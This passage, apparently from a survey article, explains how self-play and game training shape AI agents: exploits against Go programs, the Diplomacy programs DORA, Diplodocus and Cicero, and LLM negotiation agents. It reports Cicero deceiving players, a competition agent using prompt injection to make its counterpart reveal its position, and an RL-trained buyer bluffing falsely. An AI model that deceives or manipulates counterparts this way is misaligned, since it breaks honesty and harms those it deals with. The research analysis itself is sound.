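The defences helped. After nine rounds, for example, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defending program searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute. But the programs did not learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be in danger, which a human beginner can learn from a short explanation. Small changes to the ring's shape fooled them again.

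Because a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself caused it. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never encounter a position that exposes its mistake. An equilibrium strategy is still guaranteed not to lose on average, but these programs had not reached equilibrium, and their wins against people did not reveal this.

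Training against a wider range of opponents doesn't always remove an agent's exploitable weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training and similar methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. Most of the agents were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a new opponent trained to beat an agent from one of the best-known of these methods still won 97% of the time from one side of the screen and 88% from the other. Ordinary matches can fail to reveal such weaknesses. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, two programs were closely matched against each other, but their results against an opponent trained to beat them differed by 28 percentage points.

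An AI system that learned strategy by self-play might therefore be excellent on average and still lose to people who found the right trick. However, Wang and colleagues could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed. People facing an AI system in a real conflict could practise this way only if they had a copy of it, and they might not get a second chance if a trick failed.

### What real contests lack

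The accounting firm's market differs from Stratego in almost every respect that makes self-play work:

| Stratego | The accounting firm's market |
|---|---|
| The rules never change | The tax office can change them at any time |
| A new game starts from the same rules in an instant | The firm can enter the market only once |
| There are two players with a known set of moves | A foreign company may arrive, or accountants may build their own software |
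| After a training game, the computer knows every hidden piece | The firm may never find out what its rivals believed |
| Capturing the flag wins the game | The firm may gain customers and lose money, with no agreed end date |

Even small changes to the rules can do a lot of harm to the performance of programs trained by self-play. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned small games this way. In one family of poker games, the adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much harm as random removals in a small game, and 4.8 times as much in a larger one. The programs did not recover with more training.

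The lack of an agreed winner is a deeper problem, because the guarantee behind equilibrium play applies only when one side's gain is the other side's loss. The accounting firm and its rivals can all lose money in a price war, and can all profit if they avoid one. A strategy that treated every rival's gain as the firm's loss would not account for these shared outcomes.

Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for many strategic problems where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". For a board game, the rules are the simulator. A simulator of the accounting firm's market would also have to predict how the rivals behave, and self-play can't supply this knowledge. If copies of the firm's own program played the rivals, they would respond to a price cut as the program would, but the real companies may respond quite differently.

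## What changes when players must negotiate?

Game theorists call a contest like the accounting firm's market a general-sum game, because the players' gains and losses need not cancel out. A computer can still play millions of such games against itself and score every one. But a program that excels with copies of itself may do badly with people, who expect different behaviour from their partners.

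### Why self-play can learn the wrong conventions

Suppose the accounting firm and a payroll company want their products to exchange data. Each has to choose format A or B before knowing the other's choice. If the formats match, each company gains 1. Otherwise, both gain nothing. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, since neither company could gain by switching alone. Both choosing B is an equilibrium too.

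A program that practised this game against itself would settle on whichever format happened to do slightly better in the early rounds. If it settled on B, it would then score 1 in every practice game. But if 90% of real payroll companies use format A, the program would average only 0.1 with them, and its developers couldn't have seen this coming from its training scores. More practice wouldn't help, because the program would already have a perfect score. If a game involved ten such choices and self-play settled each one by chance, only about one training run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would match human habits on all ten.

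Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Even when they have several equilibria, all of them give a player the same average result, and a strategy from one is still safe against a strategy from another. In the data example, by contrast, combining A from one equilibrium with B from the other leaves both companies with nothing.

Language is an extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a program that learned to communicate only by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained agents to bargain over objects such as books and hats, which the two sides valued differently, and rewarded each agent with the total value of the objects it obtained. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues)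 reports that self-play in such work produced language that people could not interpret, even though the agents did well at the task. The Facebook researchers therefore had the learning agent practise with a fixed model that imitated human negotiators, and then tested it on people.

### Diplomacy before Cicero

Much of the research on AI and negotiation uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players talk in private, write orders for all their units, and reveal the orders together. A unit often needs support from another player's unit to take a defended territory, and the support counts only if it matches the move. Players therefore make deals every turn, but the rules don't force anyone to keep them.

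If nobody wins outright, the players share the score. A common rule gives player i

Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²,

where C is a player's number of supply centres. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or about 14.3%. Like six-player poker, the game as a whole is zero-sum but lacks the guarantee of two-player games, and here the rules allow alliances.

Researchers started with "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids messages, so players can cooperate only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. The self-play version did better among other self-play agents, but worse among agents that imitated people.

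*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then introduced DORA, a program trained without data from human games. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in one turn, far too many to compare. DORA used one network to suggest promising orders and another to estimate the value of the positions they led to. It also tried small changes to the best suggestions and calculated an approximate equilibrium among these options. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck.

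Results differed in the seven-player version, where one program played against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
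| Self-play that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA got slightly less than an equal share when it played among programs that played like people, and SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA. The two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training, but they also did badly when they played together, apparently because each had learned its own way of cooperating. The fifth row shows that self-play was still very useful when it started from human habits.

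In a later tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues organised, DORA averaged 13% against people and ranked 32nd of 43 participants. The people ranged from beginners to experts, so DORA was roughly an average player with seven players, although it was superhuman with two, because its conventions were unusual.

### Planning with a model of human play

A program can avoid strange conventions by copying people, but then it also copies their mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a compromise called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high score but stays fairly close to human habits:

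U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the average score that policy π should earn, and τ is a policy that imitates people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the cost of departing. The best policy under this formula gives action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated score. Suppose people attack in 20% of similar positions and defend in the other 80%, and that attacking would raise the player's average score from 0.10 to 0.15. With λ = 1, piKL gives attacking a 21% chance, almost the same as the human rate. With λ = 0.1 the chance is 29%, and with λ = 0.01 it is 97%. In tests on no-press Diplomacy, a version with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did, but scored much higher.

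Bakhtin and colleagues used this kind of planning during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. It modeled the other players as following human habits to varying degrees, and used a small λ for its own moves. This kept its self-play games close to ones people might play, so it learned to evaluate positions it would actually meet.

Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs played 200 games with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The Diplodocus versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points, and ranked first and third among all players with at least five games. Those errors were too large to show that either version was better than the best humans. Three expert players judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to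 cooperate with.

### How Cicero negotiates

Meta's program Cicero, which appeared in 2022, played the full game and negotiated in English. Its developers had records of 125,261 online games, including 40,408 with messages, and almost 13 million messages in all. During a game, Cicero repeats five steps:

1. It predicts the other players' orders. An imitation model, which takes the board and the conversation into account, estimates what people would do. The piKL method then raises the probability of orders that would benefit the player who gives them. If a promise would be costly to keep, Cicero therefore doesn't fully rely on it. The predictions also allow for deals among other players that Cicero can't see.
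2. It chooses its own orders. It looks for the ones that should score best against the predicted orders, with a small penalty for orders that people would be unlikely to give after the same conversation.
3. It forms an "intent" for its next message, which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give. To choose the recipient's part, it considers only orders the recipient might plausibly give, and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
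4. A language model writes messages that fit the intent. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, the model may ask Italy for support there.
5. Filters remove bad messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent, and a third removes those that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by telling an enemy where it plans to attack.

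Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. In one game, Cicero was playing France and offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England refused angrily, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and defended itself. If England agreed but asked France to leave two territories undefended, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place.

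To train the language model to follow intents, the developers needed to know what human players had meant by their messages. They couldn't rely on the orders that players finally gave, because people lie and change their minds. The developers therefore trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations in which the players appeared to be honest, and used it to label every message with the orders that message implied. Experts later rated 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

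Cicero depended on human game records for its language, its labels and its predictions of other players. It learned to estimate how good a position was from millions of scored decisions in self-play, but those games also used piKL to stay close to human play. The developers didn't simulate conversations during self-play because that would have taken too much computation, so Cicero never learned from the results of its own conversations.

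In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, against 82 people who did not know which games included an AI player. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Cicero scored more than double the human average, but this comparison adds no information beyond the 25.8%, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the other six players must therefore average (100 − 25.8)/6 ≈ 12.4%.

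### Did Cicero win by persuasion or by tactics?

Diplodocus had already scored 26% to 27% against people without sending any messages. The opponents and the version of the game differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a program can score as well as Cicero did without great persuasive skill.

Meta AI published Cicero's code, which allowed other researchers to test it. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The people knew they were playing with an AI system. Cicero won 20 of the games, which the researchers took as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games even if all players had been equally good. Supply centre counts are better evidence, because Cicero finished with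 more centres than people did, on average, as each of the seven powers, though its lead as Italy was only 4.1 to 3.9.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation began. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned to follow it. People and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, with these success rates:

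| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. However, they became fairly good at recognising Cicero during a game, and may have rejected some of its suggestions because they came from a computer. They suspected 14% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7% of messages from people. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the original league, where nobody knew which player it was.

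Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with only copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. Copies whose messages contained only plans for moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. This shows that copies of Cicero hardly need to talk to each other, but not that Cicero could stay silent among people, who might then ally with somebody else.

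USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* quotes Jonathan May, who worked on the study, saying that Cicero's messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is hard to reconcile with the experts' ratings, unless May meant its longer-term strategy. Cicero's developers acknowledged that it considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A human player might help a neighbour in spring to earn a favour two years later, but Cicero could not plan such an exchange through conversation. Its success is therefore good evidence that training can teach tactics for dealing with people, but much weaker evidence that it can teach long-term alliance building.

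### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said that it would never intentionally betray an ally. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this, based on transcripts of its games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Another time, after a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

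Cicero's design explains some of its broken promises. Its messages had to fit its plan at the time, but nothing required it to keep a promise after the plan changed. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it reassured England. They define deception as regularly producing false beliefs in others while pursuing some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions.

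The transcripts show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. An automatic detector built by Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the flags were wrong, and the detector missed vaguer promises such as offers of alliance, so these rates are rough. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used part of Cicero to identify proposals likely to be deceptive, and notes that it is hard to measure how much deception helps the deceiver and harms the victim.

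How often people lied may be better evidence about trust. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more freely because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

### Language models that negotiate without special training

Later Diplomacy programs relied more on general language models. Richelieu (2024) uses a language model that gains experience by playing against itself, and DipLLM adapts an existing model with relatively little extra training. Other researchers built software that lets language models play the full game, including messages, with no special training. These projects need far fewer human game records than Cicero did, partly because the models were trained on a great deal of human conversation. The developers tested Richelieu and DipLLM mainly against other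 programs, so the results can't show whether their conventions suit people.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Researchers at MIT held a competition to find out what makes these agents effective. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the total in the later published version at more than 180,000.

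In the 2025 version, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents negotiated a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares mostly about the move-in date might accept a higher rent to get it. The organisers scored each agent on how much it gained, how much both sides gained together, how its counterpart felt about the negotiation, and how quickly it reached agreement.

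The participants learned by testing their agents' instructions and rewriting them after seeing the results. The agents were not trained with reinforcement learning. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and so earned more in the negotiations with several issues, but they got less from each deal than colder agents. More dominant agents got better terms.

The agent best at gaining value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its negotiating position. But its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and guarded its own plans against such tricks. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the top 10% for its own gains, joint gains and its counterparts' ratings.

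The organisers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, for a total of 1,550 negotiations by the 2025 report. People's impressions of a negotiation correlated moderately with the agents' (r = 0.54), so the agents' ratings are a usable but imperfect substitute for people's. An agent that cheated its counterpart got a poor rating, but it never had to negotiate with that counterpart again.

### Agents trained on the price of a deal

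A computer can check the price of a deal, so developers can use it as a verifiable reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products listed on Amazon. The buyer had a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agreed on price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

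With a budget of $100 and a seller's cost of $60, a price of $70 gives the buyer a reward of 0.75. Walking away gives zero. If the budget is below the seller's cost, any deal gives the buyer a negative reward, so it does better to walk away. The buyer also receives −1 for offering more than its budget.

During training, the buyer negotiated with a non-learning copy of the same model, and software prevented this seller from selling below cost. At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. It soon learned to start very low, but then the seller often refused to deal. The buyer raised its opening offers somewhat, and later lowered them again as it got better at keeping the seller talking. By then, the two reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible.

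| Buyer | Reward against the seller used in training | Reward against GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| After training | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when the seller was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4 also did worse as a buyer against this tougher seller, and its reward was about half the trained buyer's, so some of the trained buyer's skill carried over to a new opponent. The trained buyer's reward was only 0.12 against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer. All these sellers were language models, which may give in to pressure that people would resist.

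Related work trained sellers instead of buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, 2026) rewarded a seller for its economic results in dealing with several buyers. The seller learned to open with high prices, ask questions to find the buyers who would pay most, and close deals with them. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extended the problem to a seller with several similar products and a limited number of messages. The seller had to decide which buyer should get which product, and whether to send another message to a reluctant buyer or try someone else. It was rewarded for its total surplus, meaning its combined gain from all sales. The trained model matched or beat much larger models, including in simulated markets with new kinds of buyers and different price ranges.

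This last task involves more strategy than haggling over one price, because the agent has to divide a scarce resource among several opportunities. The feedback horizon is still short, because the seller learns its total surplus as soon as the messages run out. The simulator can then start again with new buyers who know nothing about the seller's past behaviour.

### Why is trust harder to score?

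In one test negotiation, the trained model was the buyer and had a budget of $56. It opened at $10 and worked up to $30, then falsely told the seller that it could go no higher. The seller accepted. The reward depended only on the price, so the bluff earned a high score.

A real seller might find out later and demand more next time, or warn others. Suppose that the accounting firm bluffs a supplier into a price $20,000 lower, and the supplier then charges $5,000 more in every later contract. If a bluff gains g now and costs l in each later deal, and each deal counts δ times as much as the one before, the bluff pays only if

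g > δl / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the right side is $45,000, so the firm would lose by bluffing. Training an agent on single deals in effect sets δ to zero, so the agent will learn to bluff whenever bluffing brings any gain.

The formula is easy to put into a training program, but l is very hard to measure. If the supplier raises its price next year, the cause may be the bluff, inflation or a new sales manager. If it gives the contract to someone else, the firm may never hear why. The firm can survey people about how much they trust it, as the MIT competition did with its agents, but an agent trained on the answers might learn to seem trustworthy without being so. Even price is easier to score in a simulation than in real life, because the buyer's reward depends on the seller's cost, which the researchers knew but a real buyer seldom learns.

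Designers can include the consequences of broken promises in a simulation by deciding how others will react. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind with agents that made simple agreements about their next moves in Diplomacy. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. When agreements were not binding, agents that broke their promises won almost three times as often as those that always kept them.

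The researchers then made the other agents retaliate against any agent that broke an agreement. Once most agents retaliated, simple promise-breakers won less often than agents that kept their word. An agent that adapted to these conditions learned to break agreements very rarely, though it still gained a slight advantage from breaking them. Retaliating also put the agents that did it at a disadvantage, so they might learn to stop.

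An agent can therefore learn from game results that its reputation matters, if its partners remember what it did and respond during the same episode. But the researchers chose how strongly the other agents would retaliate, and no people took part. An agent trained this way would learn how much dishonesty hurts its results in the simulation. If real suppliers forgave more easily or talked to one another more, the agent would misjudge the consequences of breaking a promise.

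## Does skill learned in games carry over to other tasks?

An agent trained on simulated deals may misjudge real suppliers, but the practice could still make it better at other things. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. With games, it's easy to confuse three claims about transfer:

- Training on games improves general reasoning, for example in mathematics.
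- Training on games improves strategic action elsewhere, for example in negotiation or management.
- General training improves play in games that a model has never practised.

Researchers have mostly tested whether skill learned in games carries over to general reasoning, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem. But an AI adviser that got better at algebra by playing poker might not know when an accounting firm should cut its prices.

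### Self-play on three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a trading game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. All three games are zero-sum, so the rules alone determined the score: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

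One side of a game can have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore subtracts a baseline from each result, using a running average of the scores for that side of that game. A win scores 1, so if the first player averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model soon stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

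Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Six covered mathematics, and the other two covered science and general knowledge. The game training had included no such questions.

| Model | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
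| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, improved by 8 to 10.5 points. The last two models, which had already been trained further in following instructions or in reasoning, improved by 2 points or less. A likely explanation is that self-play taught the base models to reason at length before answering, which other kinds of training also teach.

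Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very little strategy to learn, so the improvement can't have come mostly from strategic skill.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of which habits transferred. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in about 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated average winnings in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The models seem to have kept the habits that were useful in mathematics. However, another language model classified the reasoning, and the habits could have become more common without causing the higher scores.

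### Why might reasoning learned in games fail to transfer?

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to carrying skill over from games to other tasks. First, a model can win with rules of thumb that apply only to the game. It may learn that a king beats a queen, rather than the more useful method of listing the possible cases and comparing their average results. Both can win the same hand, so a score for winning rewards them equally. Second, a game's rules and setting stay the same throughout, whereas in mathematics each step can change the problem.

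Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning. If A is the score that SPIRAL would use, Stratagem replaces it with

A′ = φA + 0.2ψ.

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. The grade ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper and adapts during the game. A win that SPIRAL would count as 0.7 counts as 0 if both grades are 0 and as 0.9 if both are 1.

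With this method, a small model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. Its score on another competition, AMC 2023, rose from 50% to 60%. Results on such small tests are unreliable. Liu and colleagues reported that SPIRAL raised the same base model's AMC score from 42% to 62%, but when Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL, the score fell from 50% to 45%.

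Stratagem also loses some of the advantage of using games, because its training score depends partly on GPT-4's grades. Without the grade for adapting, the AIME score was 13%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from what GPT-4 had learned about good reasoning rather than from the games.

### How GameSmith makes and checks new games

Self-play of this kind also needs a supply of games, which people have mostly had to write by hand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, built a system in which language models write new zero-sum games instead. Their experiments also revealed a drawback of practising only a few small games. As four models practised SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from about 7–13% of games to 25–31%, which left the models less to learn from. The system works in five steps:

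1. GPT-5 writes the rules of a game in which players place pieces on a grid, bet on hidden cards or trade resources.
2. GPT-5 also writes code for the new rules and inserts it into a fixed template. The template controls what each player sees and awards the final score, and GPT-5 can't change it.
3. Automatic tests play the game twice with the same random numbers and the same moves, but with one thing changed. If a test swaps the opponent's hidden cards, for example, the other player should see no difference until the cards are revealed.
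4. A different model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the same rules without seeing GPT-5's code. If the two versions ever disagree about the result, the system rejects the game.
5. The system makes variants by changing the rules, the size of the game, or the symbols and words that describe it.

GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. With SPIRAL's three games and all the variants, the total came to 336 versions. In one of the new games, a player who completes a line loses. In another, the hand closest to a target total without going over wins.

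To test the checks, Li and colleagues deliberately put faults into SPIRAL's games, and the checks caught all 30 faulty versions. When the fault swapped the winner and the loser, only the comparison with the independently written version caught it, since the game otherwise worked normally. Without that comparison, a model could have trained on the game and learned to lose. The researchers also checked ten of the new games by hand against their written rules. Eight matched exactly, and the other two had small differences.

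### How GameSmith reduces noise in the scores

SPIRAL's running averages work when a model plays the same three games thousands of times. With hundreds of variants, a model plays each one only a few times, and an average of so few results depends mostly on luck. A bad average adds noise, so the model needs more games to learn the same thing, although it doesn't push training in the wrong direction overall.

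GameSmith's method, called CRAB, combines two estimates of the score that a player should expect:

b = (nȳ + κm) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average score in n other recent plays of the same game from the same side. The prediction m comes from results in the whole collection and depends on the game's rules, its size and who moves first. The number κ sets the prediction's weight. Suppose m = 0.1 and a player won three of the four other plays and lost one, so ȳ = 0.5. With κ = 4, the value Li and colleagues used, ȳ and m get equal weight and b = 0.3.

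In a test with a partly trained model, the recent average alone had a mean squared error of 0.240 and the prediction alone 0.129. Combining them reduced the error to 0.096.

CRAB also takes into account how good the player's position was before each move:

Aₜ = R − b − 0.5V(sₜ)

The value V runs from −1 to 1, and the template calculates it from the rules, for example by finishing the game from a board position 16 times with random moves. With b = 0.3, a winning player's move scores 0.4 from a good position (V = 0.6) and 1.0 from a bad one (V = −0.6), so the moves in a game no longer all get the same score. This helps a little with credit assignment, but it requires rules that a computer can run.

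### How much of the gain comes from games?

GameSmith first trains a model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning as it plays the games against itself. The smaller model then improves by self-play with CRAB. On 13 benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play.

Most of this improvement did not depend on games. Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B solve problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, and trained another copy of the small model on the same amount of text from its solutions. That copy scored 60.8, a gain of 15.3 points, compared with the 17 points gained by imitating game play.

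| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating GameSmith play | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on games gave better results than training on other problems for three models and much worse results for the fourth. The average advantage of games was only about 0.6 points. However, the games required no human answers, while the non-game training needed problems with known answers. The first model also scored higher in mathematics after imitating game play (45.7) than after training on the non-game material (40.6), even though 43% of that material was competition mathematics. Imitating play of SPIRAL's three games gave only 39.6 in mathematics. Li and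 colleagues attribute GameSmith's lead over those three games partly to the arithmetic in its card and trading games.

The written reasoning mattered more than the moves. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained the first model on the moves alone, its score fell to 28.8, far below its starting score, because it had learned to answer without reasoning first.

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The models had no teacher to imitate in this stage, so these gains are better evidence that playing games helps. But the researchers did not compare self-play with the same amount of reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as mathematics problems. They also selected the self-play model from several versions saved during training, while the imitation scores come from the final version. This probably makes self-play look slightly better than it was.

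Adding more kinds of game helped more than adding more recordings of the same kinds. With the same amount of training material, imitating 23 kinds of game instead of 4 raised the first model's average from 59.1 to 63.5. When the model trained on all 29 kinds, it gained almost nothing from more than about 1,000 recorded games. A system that can keep inventing games might therefore produce further gains, although all 29 kinds came from the same three templates.

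The 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic, spatial reasoning, and tracking tasks such as working out who holds which object after several swaps. None of them tests strategy, since none has an opponent who responds to the answers or requires long-term planning.

### Does game training improve strategic action elsewhere?

Agents often get much better at the tasks they train on and only slightly better at others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in four others. The five environments were an online shop, questions to answer with a search engine, a household, a simple grid world, and a text game about crafting items.

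The two models improved by an average of 51 and 41 percentage points in the environment they were trained in, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in other environments. Transfer was better between similar tasks. For example, training on the search questions raised the larger model's score in the online shop by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request.

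Some training made performance on other tasks worse. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score in the online shop fell from 29% to 10%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the model seems to have come to rely on that list.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by training an agent in many environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on the shop and then the crafting game, it scored slightly better at crafting than a model trained on crafting alone and kept almost all of its skill in the shop. If strategy works the same way, developers would need practice tasks for many kinds of strategic problem. None of the five environments involves negotiating or managing a business, so the study doesn't show how well those skills would transfer.

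SPIRAL comes closer to a direct test, because Liu and colleagues trained some models on one game and tested them on the others. These are the models' win rates at Simple Negotiation against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, no game training | 15.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 30.5% |
| Kuhn poker only | 28.7% |
| Simple Negotiation only | 39.1% |
| All three games | 33.2% |
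| Ordinary instruction training, no SPIRAL games | 46.2% |

In SPIRAL, practising tic-tac-toe nearly doubled a model's win rate in a negotiation game. The gain may have had little to do with strategy. At tic-tac-toe and poker, the base model won less often than a program that moved at random, which suggests that it often failed to make a legal move. If so, any training that taught it to follow the rules would have helped. A model with ordinary instruction training, which had not practised any of SPIRAL's games, negotiated better than all the models that had. Training on negotiation alone lowered the win rate at poker from 21.5% to 16.8%.

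The model trained on all three SPIRAL games was also tested on three games it had not trained on: Snake, a dice game, and a game about deceiving the other player. It won 72% of these on average, compared with 66% for the ordinary instruction-trained model. This is modest evidence that game skill can transfer to other games, but weak evidence about management or negotiation with people. A better test would give one model practice on games and an otherwise identical model the same amount of practice on mathematics, then compare how they handle the same real negotiations.

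Research on people also gives little reason to expect far transfer, the psychologists' term for improvement on very different tasks. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons and found that the benefits for other skills, including mathematics, were small or absent in well-controlled experiments, especially those that compared chess with another activity. Language models learn differently from people, so these results are only suggestive.

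### Do general models notice what a long game requires?

If general training already makes models good at unfamiliar games, developers may not need game training to teach strategy. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) tests whether it does, using the computer game Civilization VI in a project called CivBench. Players develop a country over hundreds of turns and can win through science, culture, war, religion, diplomacy or total score, so they have to work out which kind of victory each rival is pursuing.

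GPT-5 scored 99% on the author's earlier quiz of 3,497 questions about British law and government, but a high score on such a quiz is weak evidence that a model can govern. For the Civilization test, the author built 76 tools that let models observe the game and act through text.

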